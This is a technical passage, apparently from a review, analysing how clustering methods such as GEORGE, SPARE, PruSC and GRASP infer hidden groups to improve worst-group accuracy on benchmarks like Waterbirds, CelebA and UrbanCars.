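With four centres, the best solution puts one centre on each combination of bird and background, whatever the distances. All four clusters are pure, and equal weights raise the land images from 5% to 50% of the class, compared with 33% for three clusters. But k-means improves its initial centres step by step and can stop at a worse solution. If it starts from four randomly chosen images, the chance that they show four different combinations is about 0.3%. Restarting many times, or choosing starting points that are far apart, makes a good solution more likely.

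Four centres are also enough only because the example has two kinds of bird. If the class consists of gulls, pelicans, mallards and loons, all equally common and equally far apart, four centres split it by species once $e$ exceeds about $0.59d$, and the land images again have no cluster of their own. A fifth centre raises the threshold back to $1.38d$. In general, k-means needs one more centre than the nuisance variation has values, and nobody knows that number in advance. Each extra cluster also weakens the correction by shrinking the land images' share of the retraining data, which is 20% if they have one of five equally weighted clusters.

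Training makes clustering more likely to find a spurious attribute, because a background that predicts the label helps the network classify and the kind of waterbird doesn't. ERM training therefore favours keeping $d$ large relative to $e$. Other variation still competes with the spurious attribute when something other than the embedding is clustered. For example, clusters of heat maps can follow background colour.

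### Overlap in the early output

SPARE's theory assumes that the core and spurious vectors are orthogonal. To see what happens when they are not, write each input as

$$x=y\,c+a\,s+\xi$$

where $y=\pm1$ is the class, $a=\pm1$ is the attribute, $c$ and $s$ are the core and spurious vectors, and $\xi$ is noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Early in training, the network's weights are proportional to the average of $y\,x$, which is $c+rs$. Here $r$ is the correlation between $y$ and $a$, or 0.9 if 95% of the examples in each class follow the spurious correlation. The network's output on $x$ is then proportional to $(c+rs)\cdot x$. For two groups of the same class, the average outputs differ by

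$$2\left(r\lVert s\rVert^2+s\cdot c\right)$$

and the noise in the output has standard deviation $\sigma\lVert c+rs\rVert$.

The first term is the same as in the orthogonal case. The second comes from the overlap. It is positive if water makes any bird look more like a waterbird, and negative if, say, glare from the water hides the markings that identify waterbirds. The table shows the effect for vectors of length one, with $r=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$. The last column gives the highest worst-group accuracy that any linear classifier could reach, even with perfect group labels.

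| Cosine between $c$ and $s$ | Distance between groups, in noise units | Accuracy of a halfway cut on each group | Best possible worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0 | 50% | 81% |
| −0.5 | 1.7 | 80% | 96% |
| 0 | 2.7 | 91% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 97% | 81% |

Positive overlap makes the groups easier to find because the core part of the output also depends on the attribute. In the orthogonal case, the groups are closer together than the 3.6 standard deviations that a 5% minority needs to form its own peak. In this example, the minority forms its own peak only once the cosine reaches about 0.65. But a large overlap of either sign makes the task itself harder. With a cosine of 0.9, the clusters would be good, but group DRO could reach at most 81% accuracy on the worst group.

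The distance between the groups is zero when the cosine equals $-r\lVert s\rVert/\lVert c\rVert$. A weaker correlation needs less overlap to hide the groups. For example, with $r=0.5$ and $s$ and $c$ of equal length, a cosine of −0.5 is enough. At this cosine, the weights are perpendicular to $s$, so the output doesn't depend on the attribute and the network is equally accurate on both groups. The linear model's weights keep this direction throughout training.

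Partial cancellation does more damage. With a cosine of −0.5, the early network correctly classifies about 98% of the majority but only 62% of the minority, so its accuracy on the minority needs improving. However, the two groups are only 1.7 noise units apart, so a clustering algorithm has little chance of separating them.

The example that Sohoni and colleagues use to show that ERM can fail on rare groups has a mild overlap of the helpful kind. Its core vector is $(0,3)$ and its spurious vector is $(4,1)$, so their cosine is about 0.24. Along the direction that ERM learns, the two groups of a class are 7.1 units apart, compared with 6.7 if the vectors had the same lengths but were perpendicular. The direction that group DRO finds, $(-1,4)$, is perpendicular to the spurious vector.

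Overlap matters this much only because the output is a single number. In the full input, the two groups of a class are $2\lVert s\rVert$ apart along $s$ whatever the cosine, which is four noise units in the example. A method that clusters the full vectors avoids the overlap but has to deal with all the nuisance variation. The early output leaves out any nuisance variation that is equally common in both classes and perpendicular to $c$ and $s$.

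If the nuisance variation overlaps with the class feature, the output has both problems. Suppose the orthogonal case also has a balanced nuisance attribute whose vector has length one and a cosine of 0.5 with $c$. This attribute shifts the output by 1.0, compared with 1.8 for the spurious attribute. Even without noise, k-means with two centres then splits the majority in half and puts all the minority images in a cluster with one of the halves, where they make up 9.5% of the cluster. GEORGE's clusters of the loss component also had high recall and low precision.

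### Groups that nobody had labelled

Variation that competes with the target group can itself mark a group with low accuracy. In U-MNIST, the group of interest was the rare 8s. In 60% of the runs, GEORGE also split the 7s into two clusters with different handwriting styles, one of them mostly 7s with a bar through the stem. Sohoni and colleagues report an accuracy below 90% on these crossed 7s, lower than the 93.9% that ERM reached on the worst of the ten labelled digits.

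On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy was higher on the worst cluster than on the worst true group, as one would expect from clusters that mix easy and hard images. On U-MNIST, accuracy on the worst cluster was lower, at 92.3% for ERM, because the labelled groups didn't include the crossed 7s. A benchmark that scores only the labelled digits would count the cluster of crossed 7s as a distraction, although it reveals a real weakness.

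In the ISIC skin lesion dataset, GEORGE separated benign images with a coloured patch from those without one. In 70% of runs, it also split the benign images without a patch. At least 77% of the images in one of the resulting clusters showed lesions that had needed a biopsy for diagnosis, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The researchers had not defined this group beforehand, but recognised it afterwards from the records of how doctors had confirmed each diagnosis.

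These groups were favourable cases for clustering because both splits are close to even, where $p(1-p)$ is largest. About 48% of the benign images lack a patch, and 49% of those needed a biopsy. The patches also separated by colour in many runs, a split that seems to have no medical use. GEORGE cannot distinguish this kind of split from a medically useful one, so someone has to look at the images or compare the clusters with other records.

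Retraining the classifier after finding the biopsied lesions left its AUC on them essentially unchanged. Sohoni and colleagues argue that the clusters are still useful, because a hospital that chose its decision threshold from the overall results would get worse performance than it expected on the hard lesions. The group they measured consists of benign lesions, so the direct effect would be more false alarms rather than the missed cancers they describe.

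### Two spurious attributes at once

UrbanCars has two competing attributes, the background and the object beside the car. Yang and colleagues compared SPARE with results from an earlier benchmark. EIIL, one of the methods in that comparison, splits the data so that an ordinary network's predictions are as inconsistent as possible between the parts, then applies group DRO.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
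|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.4% | 97.6% |
| Class balancing, no clusters | 33.7% | 98.1% |
| GEORGE | 35.2% | 97.9% |
| EIIL | 50.6% | 95.5% |
| JTT | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| SPARE | 76.9% | 96.6% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 75.2% | 91.6% |

GEORGE was only 1.5 points better than class balancing, so its clusters added almost nothing. Yang and colleagues also broke down the errors of three methods. The next table shows the change in accuracy from ordinary test images to images of cars with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both.

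| Method and epoch of group inference | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, epoch 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| JTT, epoch 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, epoch 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, epoch 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| SPARE, epoch 2 | −5.3 | −3.1 | −8.9 |

For JTT and EIIL, inferring groups at epoch 2 instead of epoch 1 shrinks the object gap and widens the background gap. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the minority group these methods infer. The methods must weight this group heavily to have any effect, which strengthens any other correlation within it.

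For example, suppose 95% of urban cars have an urban background, 95% have an urban object, and the two are independent. If one cluster consists of the 5% of cars with a country background, 95% of its images still have an urban object. If this cluster and the rest of the class get equal weight, the background no longer predicts the class, but the object predicts it as well as before. Cars with both a country background and a country object rise from 0.25% to only 2.5% of the class.

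K-means has great difficulty giving the doubly unusual cars their own cluster. If three centres already cover the usual cars, the cars with an unusual background and the cars with an unusual object, and the doubly unusual cars sit in the unusual-background cluster, a fourth centre for them would remove only about $0.0024d^2$ of variance, where $d$ is the distance between the two kinds of object. Splitting the usual cars in half along some ordinary variation with standard deviation $\sigma$ would remove about $0.57\sigma^2$. A separate cluster for the doubly unusual cars would therefore remove more variance only if $d$ were more than $15\sigma$.

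SPARE may avoid this problem because it clusters the model's output, which adds up the influence of both attributes. A car with two unusual attributes has the least typical output, and cars with one lie in between. Splitting the outputs into two clusters would separate the 90.25% of cars with no unusual attribute from the 9.75% with at least one. With $\lambda=2$, SPARE's setting for this dataset, about 90% of the draws would then come from the smaller cluster. Cars with an unusual background would make up about 46% of the sample, and so would cars with an unusual object, so neither attribute would help much in predicting the class. This would explain SPARE's small gaps, but it assumes that the two attributes affect the output about equally and that the groups separate cleanly.

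SPARE's reported results on UrbanCars are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues say they compute worst-group accuracy by subtracting the largest gap from the accuracy on ordinary test images. This matches the reported figures for JTT, where $95.9-40.1=55.8$, and for EIIL, but for SPARE it gives $96.6-8.9=87.7$, not the reported 76.9. SPARE would be about level with group DRO at 76.9% and more than 12 points better at 87.7%. Either figure puts it far ahead of the other methods that have to infer their groups.

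### Purity of clusters on CelebA

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, present evidence that competition and overlap may not be serious problems in practice. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA until it reached 95% training accuracy, and ran k-means on its embeddings of the whole training set, without splitting it by class. They measured each cluster's purity, the share of its images that have the cluster's most common value.

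| Number of clusters | Purity for hair colour | Purity for gender |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.55% | 96.48% |
| 8 | 97.01% | 97.32% |
| 16 | 97.00% | 97.80% |

The clusters were purer for gender than for hair colour, although the network had been trained only on hair colour. Le and colleagues conclude that spurious attributes shape the clusters in a trained network's embedding.

However, gender purity would be high here even if the clusters reflected only hair colour. By the paper's counts, 54,585 of the 74,560 training images show men, so a single cluster containing every image would have a gender purity of 73.2%. Hair colour raises this baseline further, because the training set contains 53,483 men who are not blond and 18,417 blond women, and so hair colour and gender agree in 96.4% of the images. Clusters that separated the images perfectly by hair colour alone would therefore have a gender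 purity of 96.4%, and the measured values are only 0.1 to 1.4 points higher.

The difference between the two purities is more informative. If each cluster consists mostly of blond women or mostly of non-blond men, images of these two groups count the same way for both purities. Any difference then comes from the 2,660 images, 3.6% of the total, that show blond men or non-blond women. If the purities are averages over all images, the numbers for four clusters imply that about 63% of these exceptions lie in a cluster that matches their gender and 37% in one that matches their hair colour. The share that matches gender is about 54% for eight clusters and 61% for sixteen. Gender therefore seems to have influenced the clusters more than hair colour did, though far less than purities above 96% suggest.

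Purity can also differ little between useful and useless clusters. GEORGE's loss-component cluster for blond men on CelebA consisted mostly of women, so it counts as female and the purity of the blond class stays at its minimum of 94%. The much better cluster from the pretrained embedding would raise purity to only about 98%, yet it was accompanied by a gain of more than 30 points in worst-group accuracy.

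The paper's plots probably exaggerate the separation too. Le and colleagues show the embeddings in two dimensions, coloured by whether the person is female, young or bearded, and each attribute occupies a distinct region. But they left out images with more than one of these attributes to make the plot easier to read. This removed young women and young bearded men, who might have filled the space between the regions.

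The dataset also differs from the version of CelebA on which GEORGE struggled. In Le and colleagues' training counts, 92% of the women are blond, compared with 24% in their test set. Hair colour and gender agree in only 55% of the test images. Encoding gender helps a network much more when the two agree 96% of the time, so good clusters in this setting are not strong evidence that the clusters will be good under a weaker correlation.

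### Breaking up the clusters by pruning

Le and colleagues use the clusters in PruSC, a method that removes part of the trained network instead of training a new one. It runs k-means with eight centres on the embeddings of all training images. If at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, that class is dominant, and the cluster's images from other classes are "hard cases", such as a blond man among men who are not blond.

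Clustering the whole dataset mostly recovers the class labels. PruSC uses this to find hard cases, which are images that lie among images of another class and so probably share some misleading attribute with them. It then builds a class-balanced training set about a tenth of the original size, taking all the hard cases first and filling the remaining places evenly from the clusters.

PruSC next freezes the network's weights and learns which of them to keep. The loss combines classification error, a penalty for each weight it keeps, and a contrastive term. For an image with embedding $z$, let $A$ contain the embeddings of some images of the same class in other clusters, and $B$ those of some images in the same cluster, whatever their class. Let $h(u)=e^{z\cdot u/\tau}$ measure how similar an embedding $u$ is to $z$. The contrastive term is

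$$\ell=-\sum_{u\in A}\log\frac{h(u)}{\sum_{v\in A\cup B}h(v)}$$

The parameter $\tau$ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences. The loss falls when an image moves closer to images of its own class in other clusters and away from its neighbours in its own cluster. Finally, PruSC fine-tunes the remaining weights (roughly 50%) on the small balanced set.

Competition from other variation affects this use of clusters less than it affects reweighting. If a cluster contains gulls on every kind of background, reweighting it does not correct for the background. PruSC would scatter the gulls, which is unnecessary but probably harmless, and would also scatter any cluster based on the background. Le and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA was unstable and mostly lower with fewer than eight clusters, and fairly stable with eight or more.

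The table compares worst-group accuracies, averaged over five runs. Last-layer retraining keeps the ERM network and refits only its final layer on balanced data. For ISIC, the worst group is malignant lesions with a patch, a combination that doesn't occur in the original data. Le and colleagues created it for testing by adding patches to images, and they gave artificial examples of it to the two methods that use true group labels.

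| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 49.7% | 74.9% | 34.4% |
| Last-layer retraining on PruSC's balanced set | 67.7% | 75.5% | 48.8% |
| PruSC | 89.7% | 82.5% | 75.1% |
| Group DRO with true groups | 88.7% | 87.0% | 59.0% |
| Last-layer retraining with true groups | 88.3% | 91.5% | 77.7% |

PruSC gained 40 points over ERM on CelebA and ISIC but only 8 on Waterbirds, where the balanced set alone hardly helped. Competition from variation among bird species may be the reason, because with eight centres for 4,795 images, a group of 56 is unlikely to get its own cluster.

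In further tests on CelebA with a smaller network, a ResNet-18, fitting the last layer on the balanced set raised worst-group accuracy from about 50% to 79.5%. Pruning with the contrastive term and then fine-tuning gave 89.6%, whereas pruning without that term gave 41.8%. So the balanced set accounts for most of the improvement in these tests, and the contrastive term for roughly another 10 points.

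When Le and colleagues replaced the k-means clusters with the true gender labels, worst-group accuracy fell about 5 points to 84.8%. The clusters therefore can't have helped only as a proxy for gender. Le and colleagues suspect the contrastive loss works better with groups that come from the same embedding it reshapes. Eight clusters may also capture several attributes at once, which two gender groups can't do.

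To test this, they trained PruSC once to recognise blond hair and then measured accuracy on groups defined by six attributes. The largest gain was for blond people with beards, from 42.3% to 92.1%, but the test set has only 64 such images, and many of the attributes are correlated with gender. Breaking up the clusters didn't help with every attribute. When they grouped the images by age, PruSC's worst-group accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 88.2% for ERM.

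## Choosing the embedding and the number of clusters without group labels

Clustering a class requires choosing which vectors to cluster and how many clusters to make. With group labels, one could try several options and keep the clusters that best match the groups. GEORGE makes both choices without group labels, using the silhouette score.

### What the silhouette score rewards

An image's silhouette value is $s=(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is its average distance to the other images in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the images in the nearest other cluster. A clustering's silhouette score is the average of these values over all images. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) describes choosing the number of clusters that maximizes this score as common practice.

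The formula contains only distances, so it gives a high score to any compact, well-separated clusters. The earlier class was half gulls and half ducks, with 5% of each on land. Suppose that two of its images are on average 1 unit apart if both bird and background match, 2 if only the bird matches, 4 if only the background matches, and 4.4 if neither does.

If the two clusters are gulls and ducks, a gull on land has $a=0.95\cdot2+0.05\cdot1=1.95$ and $b=0.95\cdot4.4+0.05\cdot4=4.38$, so $s=0.55$. If the clusters are land and water, the same gull has $a=2.5$ and $b=3.2$, so $s=0.22$. Even this rare image scores higher when the clusters are based on species instead of background. The table gives the averages over the whole class.

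| Clusters | Silhouette score | Share of land images after weighting the clusters equally |
|---|---|---|
| Gulls; ducks | 0.73 | 5% |
| Gulls on water; ducks on water; all land images | 0.64 | 33% |
| All four combinations | 0.50 | 50% |
| Land; water | 0.22 | 50% |

The score ranks the useless split into gulls and ducks first. Four clusters score lower than two because most images are on water, where the finer split barely lowers $a$. For a gull on water, moving the land gulls to their own cluster lowers $a$ only from 1.05 to 1, but it makes them the nearest other cluster, so $b$ falls from 4.02 to 2. GEORGE averages the score over clusters instead of images, which also puts the gull and duck clusters first.

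*When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025) reports the same bias in simulated networks, where the data are links between nodes. The score reliably found the number of clusters when they were well separated, but almost never when they were weakly separated. When one cluster was much larger than the others, the score often chose too few, because merging the small clusters raised it. A class with a strong spurious correlation has this same structure, with one dominant cluster and a few small ones.

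### How many clusters

Sohoni and colleagues tested the number of clusters on U-MNIST by fixing it instead of letting the silhouette score choose.

| Clusters per class | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 95.9% |
| 25 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 90.8% |

Five is also the true number of digits in each class. The automatic rule reached 95.7%, so it lost little accuracy here, and every setting up to 25 clusters beat ERM's 93.9%. With 100 clusters per class, the 43,542 training images average only about 218 per cluster, so many clusters hold only some of a digit's images. Sohoni and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in accuracy on the other datasets.

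The digits in U-MNIST are easy to tell apart, so this test provides little evidence about entangled attributes. The choice of embedding had a far larger effect in the same paper.

### Pretrained embeddings on CelebA

On CelebA, the silhouette score led GEORGE to cluster the loss component, which gave poor clusters. When Sohoni and colleagues switched to pretrained BiT embeddings, they ran k-means on the raw 2,048-dimensional vectors, which generally worked somewhat better than reducing them with UMAP first. The only other change was that the method no longer needed an ERM network.

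Worst-group accuracy rose from 53.7% to 87.3%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.5%. The clusters had become much better in both classes, and among people who are not blond, the clusters separated men from women with about 95% accuracy.

The BiT clusters had a much lower silhouette score than the clusters of ERM features, so GEORGE's automatic rule would have rejected the BiT embedding even though it added 34 points.

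Rejecting BiT would have been right on the other three datasets, where its clusters matched the poorly served groups less well and the final networks did worse. On U-MNIST, the 8s never formed a separate cluster. Sohoni and colleagues conclude that the task-specific information in the ERM network matters on these datasets. Gender is probably one of the most prominent differences between faces in any general-purpose embedding, whereas a general-purpose embedding of birds also has to represent species and pose.

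The silhouette score was lower for BiT on all four datasets, so choosing the embedding with the higher score gave the better one on three of the four. Always choosing the ERM features would have done equally well. Sohoni and colleagues suggest that a small validation set with group labels could help choose the embedding, but GEORGE is meant for cases without group labels.

### Why scores from different embeddings are not comparable

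*Deep Clustering Evaluation* (Wang and Ye, 2024) explains why comparing clustering scores across embeddings is unreliable. Even if a score ranks clusterings correctly when all are measured in the same embedding, Theorem 1 shows that it can favour the worse of two clusterings when each is scored in a different embedding. This can happen however much data there is, if changing the embedding can shift the score by more than any change of clustering within one embedding.

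The number of dimensions alone can create such a difference. For two round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of one and centres four units apart, the average silhouette value is about 0.7 in one dimension but only about 0.002 in 2,048 dimensions, where distances within and between the clouds are nearly equal. The clouds are equally separable in both cases. Wang and Ye prove that, under certain conditions, the score tends to zero as dimensions are added. The effect should be milder for real embeddings, which vary much more in some directions than in others, but GEORGE was comparing BiT's 2,048 dimensions with one or two.

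The silhouette score also depends on the method used to reduce the dimensions. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) reports results for bird images embedded with DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels, and reduced to a few dimensions with either t-SNE or UMAP. The same clustering algorithm recovered the species with a V-measure (a score of agreement with the true labels that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.90 after both reductions, but the silhouette score was 0.71 after t-SNE and 0.86 after UMAP. GEORGE makes the same kind of comparison when it chooses between UMAP dimensions and the loss component.

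### Architecture and newer encoders

Whether there are any clusters to find can depend on the network's architecture. On U-MNIST, the convolutional network separated the digits much better than the fully connected one trained on the same images and labels. Sohoni and colleagues show this only in a pair of plots of the digits below 5, and they don't report how GEORGE performs with the fully connected network.

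Pretrained encoders have improved a great deal since BiT. *CLUBench* (2026), a clustering benchmark, finds that k-means on good pretrained embeddings often rivals or beats methods designed for clustering images. But the benchmark scores clusters against the main classes, and the paper warns that supervised pretraining may already have put class information into the embeddings.

A better encoder may make a spurious attribute harder to find. In the animal study, CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, recovered bird species with a V-measure of about 0.71, compared with 0.90 for DINOv2. When an encoder separates species more sharply, k-means is more likely to split waterbirds into gulls and ducks rather than by background. The species scores don't show whether DINOv2 also separates backgrounds more sharply.

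*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) learns several reference points, or prototypes, for each class and lists the images closest to each one. The images closest to one waterbird prototype show gulls standing upright, on a wide range of backgrounds. Those closest to another show compact diving birds, often in scenes on land. Posture, body shape and species all influence which images are close to a prototype, as does the background.

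CLIP seems to encode the background in a usable form. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses linear structure in the embeddings of models like CLIP to build representations that don't depend on the background. On Waterbirds, the method's accuracy was nearly the same whether 95% or 100% of the training images followed the spurious correlation. But k-means may still fail to separate the backgrounds, because linear structure doesn't guarantee a gap between them.

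*Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) compares two encoders without labels by looking for sets of images that form a cluster in one embedding but not in the other. It finds some that DINOv2 separates and CLIP does not. This would help find candidate groups, although someone still has to look at the images to decide whether a cluster matters.

Another option is to combine a general encoder with the classifier's own predictions. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) does this for medical images with a modified version of an earlier method called DOMINO. It fits a mixture model in which each cluster $j$ has a distribution over CLIP embeddings $z$ and another over the classifier's predictions $\hat y$, and it maximises

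$$\sum_i \log\sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i\mid j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0$, the model clusters the general embedding without using the predictions. A larger $\gamma$ favours clusters of images that the classifier treats alike. This avoids an all-or-nothing choice between BiT and ERM features, but one must still choose $\gamma$, which again requires some measure of success.

### Other ways to choose without labels

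Wang and Ye propose ACE to replace the simple comparison of scores. ACE discards embeddings whose distribution shows no sign of more than one peak, then scores every candidate clustering in each remaining embedding. It groups the embeddings that rank the clusterings similarly, keeps the group with the highest scores, and averages the scores within it, giving more weight to embeddings that agree with many others. In simulations with 20 equally large clusters, ACE's rankings were usually closer to the true ones than those from the simple comparison.

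I doubt that ACE would have helped with BiT. It relies on agreement between embeddings, so if most of them separate gulls from ducks, the consensus will too. Its last step also favours embeddings with high scores, which is what went wrong with BiT. And the test for several peaks can miss a rare group, since a 5% minority must be about 3.6 standard deviations from the majority to produce a separate peak.

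A different criterion is whether the clusters can be reproduced. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (2025), a review, describes how to test this by clustering the training data, training a classifier to predict the cluster labels, and checking whether its predictions on held-out data agree with the clusters found there. This would filter out the meaningless fragments that appear with 100 clusters, but not a split between gulls and ducks, because that split is reproducible.

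Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, avoid choosing a number of clusters. They average the embeddings of each class and split a class into images closer to their own average and images closer to another class's average. In their theoretical model, each image has a core feature of size 1 and a spurious feature of size $B$ that agrees with the label with probability $\rho$. The rare images fall on the wrong side exactly when

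$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1$$

For the model to predict a split, the spurious feature must be about 5% larger than the core feature at $\rho=0.95$ and about 41% larger at $\rho=0.75$. Below that threshold, the method does not split the class. Li and colleagues name weaker biases as the limitation of their approach.

The rest of the method rescales the ERM embedding so that images move towards the midpoint between the averages of their class's two groups, and then trains a new last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 84.3% on CelebA. Replacing the inferred groups with random ones gave only 74.0% on Waterbirds, so the gain depends on how the images are grouped. However, Li and colleagues learned the rescaling from validation data, and the Waterbirds validation set has a far larger share of rare images than the training set.

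### Cluster-robust accuracy

After the clusters are fixed, we still have to decide when to stop training and whether the new network is better than the old one. Both decisions could be based on worst-group accuracy, but measuring it requires group labels. Sohoni and colleagues instead assign each new image to one of the clusters fitted on the training set and use the accuracy on the worst cluster, which they call "cluster-robust" accuracy.

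| Dataset, model and source of clusters | Worst cluster | Worst true group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 76.8% | 63.3% | 97.3% |
| Waterbirds, GEORGE | 78.3% | 76.2% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, ERM | 56.7% | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, GEORGE | 70.8% | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| CelebA, ERM, BiT clusters | 33.9% | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, GEORGE with BiT, BiT clusters | 83.3% | 87.3% | 91.5% |

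The substitute is far better than average accuracy, which would make the ERM networks look fine. It also helped on ISIC, where the worst cluster had an AUC of 0.893 under ERM. That is closer to the AUC of 0.875 on lesions that needed a biopsy than to the 0.922 on images without a patch, the group the researchers already knew about.

Easier images in a mixed cluster hide the network's errors on the rare ones. GEORGE's cluster for waterbirds on land had a precision of 0.19 on the training images. If the other 81% were ordinary waterbirds on water that the network classifies correctly 98% of the time, a true worst-group accuracy of 63.3% would be measured as about 91%. The measured accuracy was only 76.8%, probably because clustering by the loss component fills the cluster with difficult images of every kind, so the measure partly reflects accuracy on images the network classifies with low confidence.

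Mixed clusters can also hide improvements in worst-group accuracy. Sohoni and colleagues propose estimating the improvement from the change in cluster-robust accuracy. On Waterbirds, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy by 12.9 points over ERM but cluster-robust accuracy by only 1.5, so this estimate would have missed nearly all of the gain. On CelebA, the two measures rose by similar amounts, 13.4 and 14.1 points, although cluster-robust accuracy was about 16 to 17 points too high for both ERM and GEORGE. With the purer BiT clusters, it was only 4 to 6 points too low.

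The composition of the validation set matters as well. In the Waterbirds validation set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, and Sohoni and colleagues normally reweight it to match the training set. When they chose the stopping point by cluster-robust accuracy without reweighting, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%, almost the 83.8% it reached with true validation groups. This may be because the cluster that captures waterbirds on land is more precise in the balanced set. In training, it contains 91% of the waterbirds on land and about 20% of those on water, which gives a precision of 19%. At the same rates, its precision would be about 82% if half of the waterbirds were on land. A validation set drawn from the same distribution as the training data wouldn't offer this advantage.

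Small clusters can make worst-cluster accuracy look too low. Suppose a network's true accuracy is 95% on each of 20 clusters, and each cluster has 50 validation images. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 89% on average. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) shows how this noise affects tuning, in simulations with known groups. Choosing settings by worst-group loss improved worst-group performance with 26,000 training points, but with 260 points it could give a higher worst-group loss than choosing them by total loss.

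*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* uses a similar measure for a tree-shaped classifier whose leaves represent an easy and a hard part of each class. Its "pseudo worst-group accuracy" is the lowest accuracy of any leaf on the validation images the tree sends there, and it helps decide how deep the tree should grow. The paper reports that this measure tracks true worst-group accuracy closely, but warns that it can fall faster and stop the tree's growth too early. The measure also differs from worst-group accuracy because each leaf fixes the predicted class. A waterbird on land that the tree mistakes for a landbird therefore counts against a landbird leaf, where many correctly classified landbirds can keep the accuracy high.

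## Splitting by gradients, heat maps or mistakes instead of features

K-means on an embedding uses every difference between two images, whether or not it affects the prediction, so it can separate gulls from ducks instead of land from water. Several methods therefore replace the embedding with a signal that depends on how the network treats each image. The signal can be the gradient of the loss, a map of the pixels behind the prediction, whether the prediction was right, or the image's position relative to the class averages. GEORGE's loss component is also such a signal, but it reduces each image to a single number and so discards most of what the image shows.

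### Gradients join the error to the content

*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) addresses the problem that rare groups and mislabelled images both have high losses, although rare groups should count for more in training and mislabelled images should be ignored. If 2% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped at random, about 74 landbirds would be labelled as waterbirds, more than the 56 real waterbirds on land.

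Their method, GRASP, clusters gradients. An image's gradient describes how the model's weights would have to change to fit that image better. For the last layer of a two-class network, let $v$ be the embedding, $p=\sigma(w^\top v+b)$ the predicted probability of class 1, and $y$ the label, 0 or 1. The log loss changes with the score at the rate $p-y$, and the score changes with the weights at the rate $v$ and with the constant $b$ at the rate 1. The gradient is therefore

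$$\nabla_{(w,b)}\,\ell=(p-y)\begin{bmatrix}v\\1\end{bmatrix}$$

This gradient is the embedding with an extra entry of 1, scaled by the prediction error. Suppose the network predicts "waterbird" with probability 0.98 for waterbirds on water, which are common, and 0.3 for waterbirds on land, which are rare. The errors are −0.02 and −0.7, so the vectors shrink to 2% of their length for the common images and 70% for the rare ones.

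The scaling reduces the effect of competing variation. In the earlier example of gulls and ducks a distance $e$ apart, with 5% of each on land, a split by bird removes $0.25e^2$ of variance in the embedding. With the errors above, it removes only about $0.0007e^2$ in gradient space, because the scaling moves 95% of the gulls and ducks towards the same point. A split by background removes at least 0.022 from the last entry alone, even if land and water look identical in the embedding. The other entries can only add to this. The bird split removes more variance only if $e$ is at least 5.5 times as large as the constant entry of 1.

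For the final method, Zeng and colleagues chose a centred cosine distance, which subtracts the class's average gradient and then compares directions. Without centring, the cosine similarity between two gradients would equal that between their embeddings, because errors within a class all have the same sign and cosine ignores length. In the example, the land images make up 5% of the class but supply about 65% of the weight in the average gradient. Well-classified images have gradients near zero, so after the average is subtracted, their gradients all point in nearly the same direction and form one tight cluster.

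GRASP uses these distances to cluster the examples with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points in dense regions and marks isolated points as outliers. It then drops the outliers and runs group DRO on the clusters. For Waterbirds, Zeng and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the features of a pretrained ResNet-50 and used the regression's gradients. They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how often two groupings of the same images agree on whether a pair belongs together. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.

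| Clustering method on Waterbirds | ARI, embedding | ARI, gradients |
|---|---|---|
| K-means with two clusters per class | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| DBSCAN, ordinary distance | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| DBSCAN, centred cosine distance | 0.04 | 0.75 |

Gradients were better with every algorithm. GEORGE scored 0.28 on the same data. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending with groups defined by race and sex, GRASP scored 0.55 and GEORGE 0.20. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, GRASP scored 0.26 and GEORGE 0.14.

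But better clusters did not always lead to better classifiers. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 60.8% for ERM, 68.5% for GRASP and 75.2% for GEORGE, while group DRO with true groups reached 86.7%. Part of the explanation may be that ARI gives higher scores to pure clusters than to complete ones. For example, in a class of 1,000 waterbirds with 50 on land, a cluster that contains 25 of the 50 and nothing else scores about 0.64, while a 200-image cluster that contains 45 of them scores about 0.24. GRASP also deletes outliers, so it may delete a waterbird on land that resembles no other image.

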